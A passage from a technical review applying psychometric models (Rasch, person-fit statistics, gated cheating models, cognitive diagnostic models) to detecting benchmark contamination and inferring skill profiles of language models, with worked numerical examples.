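An analyst who looks for unexpectedly good results will find three cells with a remainder of 1. One of them is model C on item 3, which involves no exposure at all. Model A's exposure to item 1 has no remainder, so it is invisible. (A real fit won't split the boosts by plain averages, because it gives more weight to cells with uncertain outcomes, but it has the same blind spots.)

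Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes a test of 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0. The model has trained on 30 of them and gets 95% of those right, which corresponds to a boost of 2.94 logits. It gets half of the other 70 right. Its score is 28.5 + 35 = 63.5%, and the log-odds of 63.5% is 0.55, so the Rasch estimate of its ability is 0.55. The 95% interval, about 0.15 to 0.96, excludes the true value of 0.

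If every model used for calibration has trained on an item, models that have not trained on it get ability estimates that are too low. Suppose the calibration models also have an ability of 0. They solve the item 95% of the time, so its estimated difficulty is −2.94 instead of 0. An equally able new model that has not trained on the item has a 50% chance of solving it, but the calibration predicts 95%. If 30 of the 100 items are like this, the new model scores 50% and gets an estimated ability of −0.72, while the exposed models get an estimate of 0.

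Which of the two errors occurs depends on how many of the models used to calibrate the items also trained on them. Widespread exposure is probably common, because developers draw on much of the same web text, and it penalises the models that saw the fewest items.

### Person-fit statistics

Testing organisations look for preknowledge in several ways. The simplest is to check whether an examinee solved hard items while missing easy ones. The best-known person-fit statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the examinee's answers, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. Under the Rasch model this comes to

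l_z = Σ (X − P)(θ − b) / √(Σ P(1 − P)(θ − b)²)

where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over the items. A strongly negative value means that the answers are improbable. If the statistic has a normal distribution, 5% of honest examinees fall below −1.645.

The formula needs the true ability, and analysts substitute an estimate. That estimate comes from the same answers, so it makes them look less surprising than they are, and an uncorrected l_z flags too few people. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it more simply, by subtracting from the variance the part that estimating the ability removes. For the Rasch model, the corrected variance is

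Σ P(1 − P)(b − b̄)²

where b̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by how informative each item is. If all the items are equally difficult, this variance is zero and the statistic doesn't exist. That is the situation in the example of 100 items with difficulty 0. Every pattern with the same total is equally probable, so no person-fit statistic could reveal that 30 of the answers came from training.

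When item difficulties vary, the result depends on which items the model trained on. In this example, the same model takes a test with 50 items of difficulty −1 and 50 of difficulty 1, and again answers 95% of the 30 exposed items correctly.

| Exposed items | Expected score | Estimated ability | Typical corrected l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hard ones | 70% | 1.08 | −4.2 |
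| 15 easy and 15 hard | 64% | 0.70 | −1.2 |
| 30 easy ones | 57% | 0.34 | +1.6 |

The statistic reliably detects exposure to hard items but usually misses exposure to a mix of easy and hard ones. A model that trained on only the easy items looks more regular than one that trained on none. Exposure to easy items may well be the most common case, because easy problems are likelier to have copies on the web. In the Olmo 3 search, easier Codeforces problems had equivalents in the training data more often than harder ones.

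An outsider can compute l_z from a model's answers alone, which is especially useful for closed models. But Sinharay, like other analysts, treats the item parameters as known, and benchmark parameters are estimated from the answers of models that may themselves have trained on the items. A low l_z can also have causes other than training on the items. For example, a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law will miss easy law items and solve hard mathematics items. Only the training data could settle the cause, and developers of closed models don't publish theirs.

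*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023), a position paper, suggests treating such inconsistencies and unusual guessing floors as signs of contamination. Zhou and colleagues relied on guessing floors for PSN-IRT, which are weaker evidence than the inconsistencies.

### Models of leaked items

Shu (2010), in *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, gives each examinee two abilities, a true one and a higher one for leaked items. The formula is the Rasch model with a switch:

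- If the examinee is a cheater and the item has leaked, the chance of success depends on the cheating ability minus the difficulty.
- In every other case, it depends on the true ability minus the difficulty.

*Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating* (Shu, Henson and Luecht, 2013) presents a gated model and applies it to a real examination. The analyst must specify in advance which items have leaked. The model then estimates each examinee's true ability, their ability when cheating, and the probability that they are a cheater. An earlier model by Segall assumed that cheaters always get leaked items right, which is unrealistic for people and for language models.

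In the example with 100 equally difficult items, the estimated ability is 0 on the 70 unexposed items and 2.94 on the 30 exposed ones. The gap is 3.4 times its standard error, so comparing the two sets easily detects the exposure, which person fit can't detect at all. But the comparison depends on an accurate list of exposed items. If only 15 of the 30 listed items had been in the training data, and the other 15 exposed items were missing from the list, the estimated abilities would be 0.97 on the listed items and 0.39 on the rest, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors. *Advancing test security*, a study of the same problem in human testing, also reports that detection methods get much worse when the list of leaked items is wrong or incomplete.

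Shu simulated tests in which 5%, 35% or 70% of examinees cheated. The gated model rarely flagged honest examinees. It flagged most cheaters who gained a lot but fewer of those who gained little, and it missed more cheaters when cheating was widespread. With many cheaters, the leaked items look easy for everyone, so the estimated scale moves towards the cheaters' ability. This effect, which Shu calls scale shift, is the same one that lowered an item's difficulty from 0 to −2.94 above. The l_z statistic was affected more, and lost its power once about 35% of examinees cheated, unless their gains were large. A simple t-test between leaked and secure items flagged more cheaters than the gated model did, but on short tests it also flagged about 40% of honest examinees when 5% cheated.

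For a language model, the list of exposed items would have to come from its training data, which researchers can only guess at when the model is closed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, searches the web for each question and has GPT-5 judge whether the results contain it. A rule that flagged every question with any Google result did slightly better than GPT-5, but the developers kept GPT-5 because it explains its decisions. The labels are the same for every model, and a question that is on the web today may not have been in a given model's training data. The labels could serve as Shu's list, but errors in them would blur the comparison, as in the example.

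Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, dispense with the list. Their boost is

dᵢⱼ = ξᵢ × ηⱼ × δ

Here ξ is 1 for examinees with preknowledge and 0 for others, η is 1 for leaked items and 0 for others, and δ is the size of the boost. Fitting the model estimates all three from the answers. It can also use response times, because people who know a question in advance answer it faster. The model has been applied to a professional licensing test.

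Modeling preknowledge as the product of a number for the examinee and a number for the item gives the same formula as adding a second ability. If a few language models are good at law and a few items are about law, the response table will look just like one with leaked items. Chen, Lu and Moustaki accept this and assume that every deviation from the basic model comes from preknowledge. They suggest checking the assumption on older data from the same kind of examinees, with no leaked items. For language models, finding such data requires knowing which models haven't trained on the items, which is the original problem. Response times are also much less useful for language models than for people, since a language model's speed depends largely on hardware and server load.

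### Items that get easier over time

Testing organisations reuse items, so they can watch for changes in an item's difficulty. *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing* (Veerkamp and Glas, 2000) re-estimates item parameters from new answers and tests for drift with the cumulative sum, a quality-control method from manufacturing. Suppose an item's new difficulty estimates are always 0.5 logits below the original one, with a standard error of 0.3. Each drop is 1.67 standard errors, which isn't conclusive alone. The method subtracts an allowance, say 0.5 standard errors, from each drop and adds up what remains. The sum is 1.17 after one round and 5.83 after five, which is past a typical alarm threshold of 5.

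Leaked items usually spread gradually among human test takers. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* models this by letting the probability of a correct answer rise towards 1 as more test takers learn it. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, warn against monitoring the percentage of correct answers, because it also rises when more able people take the test. They instead monitor a statistic from an item response model that adjusts for the group's ability, and flag enough items to keep the expected share of undetected changed items below a limit such as 1%. Human reviewers then check the flagged items, because an item can also become easier when schools change what they teach.

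Each generation of language models could serve as a new group of test takers, and the same adjustment would allow for their growing ability. But benchmarks tend to leak as whole files, whereas examination items leak a few at a time. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, the change looks like higher ability. New training methods can also change which items are hard, as a new curriculum does for students. When developers began training models to reason at length, mathematics problems probably became easier relative to factual questions without any leak. To separate leaks from changes in training methods, an analyst would need to know what data each version trained on and when, and developers of closed models rarely disclose this in enough detail.

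Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, put both situations into one framework, in which ability changes over time and testing itself can affect it. They regard separating real growth from such artefacts as a core challenge in measuring both students and AI systems.

### How much exposure can anyone detect?

Other methods look for exposure in the model's behaviour on the text of an item, for example by checking whether it assigns the text an unusually high probability. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) worked out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* how well any such method can do. Suppose a fraction α of a benchmark's m items were in the training data, and that the score on exposed items is higher by e standard deviations on average. The average over the whole benchmark then moves by αe, while its random error is 1/√m. Detection therefore depends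 on

α × e × √m

This quantity has to reach about 2.5 for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate. Their theorem gives a similar limit for every possible test, replacing e with the largest separation that any score could achieve between the two kinds of item. If exposure does not change the behaviour that the auditor can observe, no number of items is enough.

To measure the separation, they further trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension items and compared it with a clean run. The separation was about 1.0 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. It was zero when the training data contained only the answers, so the exposure that could help a model most directly may be the hardest to detect. The next table applies the formula to these separations to give the smallest exposed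 share that an auditor could expect to detect.

| Benchmark | Items | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

These shares are optimistic because the items made up a much larger part of this small model's extra training than they would of a large model's training data. The formula also overestimated detection in small samples. In all nine settings that met the validity conditions, Shihab and colleagues found that the number of items it prescribed gave a chance of detection between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. A planner that simulated the actual test was more reliable, reaching 79% to 92% in eight settings and returning no number of items in the ninth.

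Estimating e requires two sets of control items that differ only in whether the model trained on them. This is hard even for open models. In six of their settings, a classifier that read only the text could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, because they came from different sources. Outsiders generally can't obtain such controls for closed models, and then they can't determine the separation or the exposed share without extra assumptions. A report of "no evidence of contamination" is not very informative unless it includes how much contamination the test could have found.

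Braun trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell benchmark items from reference items using the language model's internal activations. The probe takes activations from the end of the question, before the answer, because later activations could reflect whether the model knows the answer, which exposure is supposed to explain. Differences in topic or style also help the probe tell the two sets apart, so Braun estimated that effect by splitting the reference items into two dissimilar halves, then subtracted it.

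The estimate was noisier than the result it was meant to correct. One test gave a p-value of 0.0075, normally strong evidence of contamination, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the correction. No test showed contamination, even on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The method therefore can't show that a model is uncontaminated, and it requires access to internal activations, which developers of closed models don't provide.

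### Questionnaires that models recognise

Exposure affects personality tests differently because they have no right answers. It could push an answer in either direction, towards whatever profile the model associates with a good result. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and dark traits such as narcissism.

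| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a recalled item to the original (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a definition of the trait |
| Share of items whose missing keyword the model supplied | 0.39 | 0.79 | No clean baseline |
| Matching items to the traits they measure (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing, with five traits |
| Distance from a requested score, in scale points | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing, on a five-point scale |

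The average model's recall of the items was no better than a definition of the trait would give, so there is strong evidence of verbatim memory for only a few models, especially GPT-5. A model can match items to traits without having seen them in training. For example, "is talkative" clearly concerns extraversion. A model can also hit a requested score without that exposure. Qwen3-14B came within 0.15 points of the target although it supplied only 29% of the missing keywords, while GPT-4o supplied 40% and missed by 0.77.

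Han and colleagues nevertheless identify a serious problem. Many language models can recognise what each question measures and produce a chosen profile on request. An item response model could fit such answers well, yet measure the profile that a language model presents. Rewording the questions wouldn't solve this, because the language models would still detect the trait.

### Designs that separate exposure from ability

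**Fresh or private items.** If an item was unpublished when a model finished training, the model gets no boost from copies of it. The new items' difficulties must still be put on the old scale, usually by linking through old items. Suppose an exposed model with true ability 0 and estimated ability 0.55 solves half of 100 new items. The analyst will estimate their difficulty at 0.55, when it is really 0. A clean model that later solves half of them will also get an estimated ability of 0.55, so the old exposure biases the new test too. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* simulates this problem for examinations. An analyst could avoid it by linking through several models known to be clean, if they can be found, or by basing difficulties on how long humans take to solve the items.

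Evaluators can write new items, but these tend to be about new topics, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated. Private items stay out of training data longer than public ones, but outsiders can't check the answer keys, and testing a closed model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* recommends giving each model a different subset of the items, which reveals fewer items per test but requires a large calibrated collection. None of these methods prevents a model from being familiar with the format or with near-equivalent items.

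**Matched rewrites.** GSM1k is a set of school mathematics problems that its developers commissioned to match GSM8K. According to Braun, the two sets have similar human success rates, numbers of steps and answer magnitudes. A model that does much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k has therefore probably gained from exposure to GSM8K. With 100 items in each set, the smallest gap distinguishable from chance is again about 0.55 logits, the same as the inflation in the running example. With 1,000 items in each, it is 0.18 logits.

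If all models do worse on the rewrites, the new items may be harder or all the models may have trained on the old ones, and we can't tell which from the answers. But if one model drops by 0.6 logits and another by 0.1, a general increase in difficulty can't explain the extra 0.5. Differential item functioning still could, for example if the first model handles the new style of wording less well.

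Lightly rewriting the items doesn't help much. In the MuSR experiment, training on rewritten copies raised the score on the originals as much as training on exact copies, so a model that trained on the originals may do just as well on the rewrites. Comparing its scores on the two versions would then show no drop, even though both were about 20 points too high as measures of general reasoning.

Braun suggests estimating difficulty from a panel of models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data. Exposure can't lower the difficulty estimates from these models, so the calibration no longer absorbs the item part of the boost. An analyst could then hold the difficulties fixed and check which items a newer model solves unexpectedly often.

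The older models need to solve some of the items. If 50 of them have an ability of −2 and an item has a difficulty of 2, on average about one will solve it, and the standard error of the difficulty is about 1.1 logits. Older models therefore give the least precise difficulties for hard new benchmarks, where exposure matters most. Models older than a benchmark may also have trained on its items, since many benchmarks collect questions from examinations and websites that had been public for years. Even if the difficulties were known exactly, a newer model's gain on the whole benchmark could come from ability or from exposure to every item.

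## How does a cognitive diagnostic model infer skills?

A cognitive diagnostic model (CDM) infers a skill profile rather than an ability, using a Q-matrix with one row per item and one column per skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 otherwise. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2013) gives a small example.

| Item | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
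| 2 + 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 + 3) × 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two skills allow four profiles: none, addition only, multiplication only, and both.

### The DINA model

The best-known CDM is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An examinee who has mastered every skill that an item requires succeeds unless it slips, and any other examinee succeeds only by guessing. Each item has a slip probability s and a guess probability g:

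P = 1 − s with every required skill, and P = g otherwise

Lacking one required skill lowers the chance of success as much as lacking them all, and skills that the item doesn't require have no effect. The guessing probability corresponds to the floor c of the 3PL and 1 − s to the upper limit d of the 4PL, but the chance of success jumps from one to the other instead of rising along a curve.

Suppose a language model answers 2 + 3 correctly and gets the other two items wrong, and every item has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. Under local independence, the likelihood of each profile is the product of the probabilities of the three answers given that profile.

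| Profile | 2 + 3 right | 5 × 2 wrong | (2 + 3) × 2 wrong | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| Addition only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.79 |
| Multiplication only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The analyst calculates each profile's posterior probability by multiplying its likelihood by its prior probability, then dividing by the sum of these products over all profiles. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "addition only" is 0.576 / 0.729, or 0.79. Adding the posterior probabilities of the two profiles that include addition gives a 0.80 probability that the language model has mastered addition.

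The result depends on the priors. If 45% of examinees have both skills, 45% have neither and 5% have each skill alone, the same answers make "none" the most likely profile, with a probability of 0.63, and "addition only" falls to 0.32. Analysts normally estimate these shares from the response table, so a language model's profile can change when other models are added to the table. Noisy items also weaken the inference. With equal priors but slip and guess probabilities of 0.3, the probability of "addition only" is 0.56.

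### Other rules for combining skills

DINO replaces DINA's "and" with "or", so an examinee with at least one of the listed skills succeeds unless it slips. This suits an item that can be solved in more than one way, such as an equation that a student can solve by algebra or by trying out numbers. Liu, Xu and Ying (2011) explain in *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* that swapping mastery with non-mastery and right answers with wrong ones turns DINO into DINA, so proofs about one carry over to the other.

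The choice of rule can change the diagnosis. Under DINO, a language model that had mastered addition should have solved (2 + 3) × 2, so its failure on that item is evidence that it hasn't mastered addition. With equal priors, the same three answers now make "none" (0.61) more probable than "addition only" (0.34).

A more general formula, G-DINA, includes both rules. For an item that requires two skills, it is

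P = δ₀ + δ₁A + δ₂B + δ₁₂AB

where A and B are 1 for a mastered skill and 0 otherwise. The chance of success with neither skill is δ₀, each skill alone adds δ₁ or δ₂, and having both adds a further δ₁₂. Ma and de la Torre (2020), in *GDINA*, a paper on a software package, derive the simpler formulas by restricting these numbers. DINA sets δ₁ and δ₂ to zero, DINO sets δ₁ and δ₂ to the same value and δ₁₂ to its negative, and the additive model sets δ₁₂ to zero. Here are some possible chances of success on (2 + 3) × 2.

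| Profile | DINA | DINO | Additive | Unrestricted G-DINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Addition only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Multiplication only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

DINA and DINO have two parameters per item, however many skills the item requires. Unrestricted G-DINA has one for every combination of the required skills, so an item that requires five skills has 32 parameters, which is too many to estimate from the results of a dozen language models.

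Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, used a neural network to learn how skills determine the probability of success on an item. They graded each skill from 0 to 1 instead of marking it as mastered or not. For each skill that an item requires, the method subtracts the skill's difficulty on that item from the examinee's grade and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination. If an examinee has grades of 0.9 and 0.2 in two required skills, the difficulties are 0.5 and 0.6, and the discrimination is 0.8, the results are 0.32 and −0.32. Skills that the item doesn't require contribute zero. The network turns these numbers into a probability of success. All its weights are positive, so a higher grade in a required skill always raises that probability.

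This design is nearly the reverse of PSN-IRT's, which uses networks to produce the parameters but keeps the 4PL formula. A grade of 0.9 describes how well the examinee has mastered a skill, whereas a DINA posterior of 0.9 means a 90% probability that the examinee has fully mastered it.

The neural CDM can give different grades to learners with the same answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling*, fitted it to a set of mathematics answers and found that the grades differed in more than half of the comparisons between learners with identical answers. This happens because several sets of grades can predict the same answers, and training starts each learner's grades at random values and updates them in a random order. They instead compute the grades directly from the answers, so that identical answers always produce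 identical grades.

### When the answers can't reveal the skills

A test can distinguish two profiles only if they lead to different chances of success on at least one item. If the item 5 × 2 were removed from the arithmetic test, each profile would produce these results without slips or guesses.

| Profile | 2 + 3 | (2 + 3) × 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | wrong | wrong |
| Multiplication only | wrong | wrong |
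| Addition only | right | wrong |
| Both | right | right |

An examinee who can't add will fail (2 + 3) × 2 whether or not it can multiply. As Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) point out in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, any choice between classifying it as having neither skill and as having only multiplication then comes from the prior alone. If the prior makes "only multiplication" three times as probable as "neither skill", it remains three times as probable after two wrong answers. In a much-studied data set on subtracting fractions, analyses often classify people who got every item wrong as having most of the skills.

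Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying's solution is to group the profiles that no answers can separate. With three skills and items that require A, A and B, and B and C, the eight profiles form five groups:

- none, B only, C only
- A only, A and C
- A and B
- B and C
- all three

The analyst can then report a group of profiles instead of a single one. For an examinee in the second group, the test shows that they have mastered A and lack B, but not whether they have mastered C.

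To separate all the profiles under DINA, a test needs at least one item for each skill that requires that skill alone. This is enough if the analyst already knows the slips and guesses. Usually they have to come from the response table, along with the share of examinees who have each profile. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that the table can determine all of these numbers exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

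1. Each skill has an item that requires it alone.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After the analyst sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the remaining rows.

The arithmetic test fails because only two items require each skill. It also provides fewer independent numbers than DINA has unknowns. Three items have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and the shares of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. DINA has nine unknowns here: three slip probabilities, three guess probabilities and three independent profile shares. The worked example could be solved only because the slip and guess probabilities were given.

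To show why the columns must differ, Gu and Xu simulated a test with one item on skill A, one on skill B and eight that require both. The true guess probability was 0.2 on every item. With 100,000 examinees, the best estimates for the first two items were both 0.20, but 0.32 and 0.05 fitted the data exactly as well with slightly different profile shares. The eight joint items show only whether an examinee has both skills, so they can't separate the other three profiles. Adding examinees wouldn't solve this problem, but replacing one joint item with a second item on A alone would.

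An analyst can check these conditions before collecting any answers. But meeting them guarantees accurate estimates only as the number of examinees grows without limit, and the proof assumes that every profile occurs in the population, which becomes unrealistic as the number of skills rises.

### Why each extra skill doubles the number of profiles

Each skill is either mastered or not, so K skills give 2^K possible profiles. Ten skills give 1,024 profiles and twenty give 1,048,576. With 1,000 language models and twenty skills, at least 99.9% of the profiles would match none of the models.

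Analysts usually fit CDMs by marginal maximum likelihood, with the same two-step algorithm as for item response models. The first step calculates the posterior probability of every profile for every examinee, as in the worked example. Each extra skill doubles the number of profiles, which doubles both the computation in this step and the number of profile shares to estimate.

Assumptions about the skills can reduce the number of unknown shares. Ma and de la Torre describe a version in which the chance of mastering each skill depends on one general ability through a 2PL curve. Twenty skills then need 40 parameters instead of 1,048,575 shares. The program still has to go through every profile, and the assumption is awkward when the aim is to find strengths that don't follow general ability.

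*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) instead estimates a profile for each language model together with the item parameters, much as joint maximum likelihood does with abilities. The study covered 2,765 language models, 903 competition mathematics problems and 28 skills, for which the standard algorithm would have had to compute about 742 billion posterior probabilities in every round. The theory behind the estimates assumes that the numbers of language models, items and skills all grow together, so it offers little support for a table with a dozen models.

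### Making the Q-matrix

Experts usually write the Q-matrix by working out which skills each item requires. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) takes this approach to financial language models. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), this manual work, not the modelling, is the barrier to using CDMs at scale. For MMLU's 14,042 items and 20 skills, experts would have to fill in 280,840 entries.

A wrong entry in the Q-matrix distorts the item's parameters. Suppose (2 + 3) × 2 requires both skills but the matrix lists only addition. Examinees who can add but not multiply will fail the item 80% of the time, and DINA counts these failures as slips. If these examinees are as common as those with both skills, the estimated slip is about 0.45 instead of 0.1. An unnecessary entry raises the guess. If the matrix lists multiplication as a requirement for 2 + 3, and the four skill profiles are equally common,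 the estimated guess is about 0.43 instead of 0.2.

Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, found the same pattern after changing one Q-matrix entry for each item in a test of four skills. Leaving out a skill inflated the item's slip estimate, and adding one inflated its guess estimate. When the changes removed a combination of skills from the matrix entirely, many examinees with that combination received the wrong profile.

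Analysts can use such signs to find errors in the Q-matrix. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) fitted DINA to students' answers on three physics tests, then had three coders review the suggested changes to the Q-matrices. Entries changed only when all three coders agreed, and few did. Human review matters because a high slip can have other causes, such as a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

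An analyst can also estimate the Q-matrix from the response table. Liu and colleagues explain the method with their arithmetic example. For each candidate matrix, the analyst finds the profile shares that best reproduce how often examinees solve each item and each combination of items, then chooses the matrix with the smallest remaining mismatch. Suppose there are no slips or guesses, 60% of examinees solve 2 + 3, 50% solve 5 × 2, and the 30% who solve both are exactly those who solve (2 + 3) × 2. The analyst would reject a matrix in which the last item requires only addition, because it would predict that 60% solve that item instead of 30%.

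They proved that this method finds the right matrix as the number of examinees grows, provided that certain conditions hold, such as each skill having an item that requires only that skill. But a person still has to name the skills, because the answers can't show which column is addition and which is multiplication. The method also fails if every examinee has every skill, or if two skills always occur together. The second case could be a problem for language models if larger ones improve at nearly everything at once. Computation also limits the method, since 20 items and five skills allow 2^100 candidate matrices, or about 10^30.

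For the 903 mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues converted each problem and its solution into a numerical summary, grouped similar problems into 28 clusters and had Gemini 3 Pro describe the skill that each cluster shared. The starting matrix assigned one skill to each problem. The fitting algorithm could then add or change entries where the language models' answers provided enough evidence.

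### Language models as taggers

Language models can also fill in the Q-matrix. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) tested four of them on 11 fraction-subtraction items and four skills: basic subtraction, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing. When asked directly for the whole matrix, the language models agreed with an expert matrix on 87.7% of entries on average. When they solved the items step by step and labelled each step with a skill, agreement was 80.9%. Both figures are less impressive given that the expert matrix has a 1 in 32 of its 44 entries, so a matrix that listed every skill for every item would agree with it on 73%.

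The matrices also varied between runs. Over 100 repeats of each setting, about 25% of entries changed at least once with the direct request and 41% with the labelled steps. None of the 2,000 matrices met Gu and Xu's conditions, and neither did the experts' matrix. Every item that required one of the other three skills also required basic subtraction, so no item tested any of those three alone.

Even when a matrix mostly agrees with the experts' and fits the answers well, the students' skill profiles can remain uncertain. A matrix from DeepSeek V4 Flash differed from the experts' on 8 of the 44 entries but fitted the answers of 536 students just as well under DINA. Under G-DINA, only 64% of the students received the same profile from both matrices.

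In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared matrices for a 26-item thermodynamics test, using the answers of about 614 students. Each column of a matrix was a misconception, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder. With GPT-5's best matrix, a neural CDM ranked a random right answer as more likely to be right than a random wrong one 78.0% of the time, against 71.7% with the experts' matrix. But in a separate comparison, GPT-5's most confident tags covered only 41 of the experts' 76 entries and added 52 others. The researchers accept that a better fit doesn't establish that a matrix describes how students think. The test also had too few items to give each of the 34 misconceptions its own.

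### Do students' skills describe how a language model solves an item?

Even for students, a Q-matrix assumes a particular method of solving each item. The expert matrix for the fraction items assumes that a student will solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by borrowing 1 from the 4, subtracting the whole numbers and the fractions separately, and simplifying. A student who converts both numbers to improper fractions (52/12 − 31/12) never needs to borrow, and so may solve every "borrowing" item without having the skill.

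Language models may differ from the assumed method much more. In the fraction study, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models of the same general type solved mathematical tasks mainly by matching them to similar cases from training rather than by applying a general rule. Written solutions don't reliably show which method a model used, since the stated steps may not be what produced the answer. When GPT-4o mini worked through ten variations of one item, it labelled all four required skills on eight of them but got only five right.

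Exposure can produce a false skill in the same way. A language model that has memorised the answer to 2 + 3 but can neither add nor multiply will probably get that item right and the other two wrong. DINA then puts the probability that the language model has mastered addition at 0.80. Memorising only (2 + 3) × 2 would be less misleading, because "none" would remain the most likely profile, at 0.76. Exposure therefore misleads most on single-skill items, which are also the items that make profiles recoverable.

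Skill lists written for students can also omit skills that some language models lack. A skill list for a fraction test usually leaves out "reading the digits of a number correctly" and "giving the answer in the requested format" because nearly all students can do both. If a language model can't do one of them, the diagnostic model will attribute the resulting errors to slips or to a lack of the listed skills.

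An analyst can check whether the Q-matrix predicts hidden answers better than the same matrix with its rows shuffled between items. Passing would show that the matrix groups the items usefully, but not that the language model uses the named skills. Changing an item gives more direct evidence of skill use. If a language model fails (2 + 3) × 2 because it can't add, telling it that 2 + 3 = 5 should raise its chance of success considerably, while telling it that 5 × 2 = 10 should help much less unless it works backwards from the hint. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test in their planning experiment when they supplied a list of reachable situations.

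## What have skill profiles of language models shown?

Since 2025, at least four studies have produced skill profiles for dozens or thousands of language models. Language models helped build the Q-matrix in two of them, and human experts wrote it in the other two. All four argue that a profile reveals strengths and weaknesses that an average score hides. Accuracy by topic would reveal these too, so a profile has to add something beyond that.

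### Twenty-eight skills in competition mathematics

Liu and colleagues at Columbia University fitted DINA to 2,765 models' answers to 903 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They had dropped every model and problem with less than 5% correct answers, which removed 38% of the original 4,491 models and 32% of the original 1,324 problems. The profiles therefore leave out the weakest models and whatever skills the hardest problems need.

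The starting Q-matrix assigned each problem one skill, based on which of 28 groups its text belonged to. To form the groups, the researchers reduced the numerical summary of each text to 20 numbers, then repeatedly merged neighbouring problems into larger groups, heavily penalising merges between different official types, such as algebra and geometry. Every final group had at least ten problems.

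The fitting algorithm treats each entry of this starting matrix as 90% likely to be right, which is worth log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 logits. It then repeats three steps:

1. For each model and skill, it compares how well the model's answers fit with and without the skill, and draws "has it" or "lacks it" with the resulting probability.
2. For each item and skill, it does the same for the matrix entry, adding 2.2 in favour of the starting value.
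3. For each item, it re-estimates the success rates of the models that have all the required skills and of the models that don't.

Suppose the starting matrix lists only skill A for a problem, and models solve it 47% of the time if they have the required skills and 15% of the time if they don't. Among 100 models that have A but lack B, only 25 solve it. Each failure favours adding B by log(0.85/0.53), or 0.47, and each success counts against it by log(0.47/0.15), or 1.14. The net is 6.9 in favour, which outweighs the 2.2 against from the text. With thousands of models, the answers can outweigh the text for almost any entry in the matrix. Because many of the models are fine-tunes of the same few base models, the algorithm also counts much of the same evidence more than once.

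Some of the algorithm's revisions to the problems' skill labels make sense. For a problem that asks for the smallest distance from the origin to a parabola, it added "solve equations" to the original skill, "range of functions". But it also added "game theory with integers" to a problem that asks for the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700, a label the researchers call noise.

They also tested the method on artificial answers generated from DINA, starting from a Q-matrix in which they had set 10% of the entries to 0 or 1 at random. Here are four of the results with 3,000 simulated models.

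| Skills | Items | Slip and guess | Item rows recovered | Single skills recovered | Whole profiles recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 99.7% | 96% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 98.2% | 61% |
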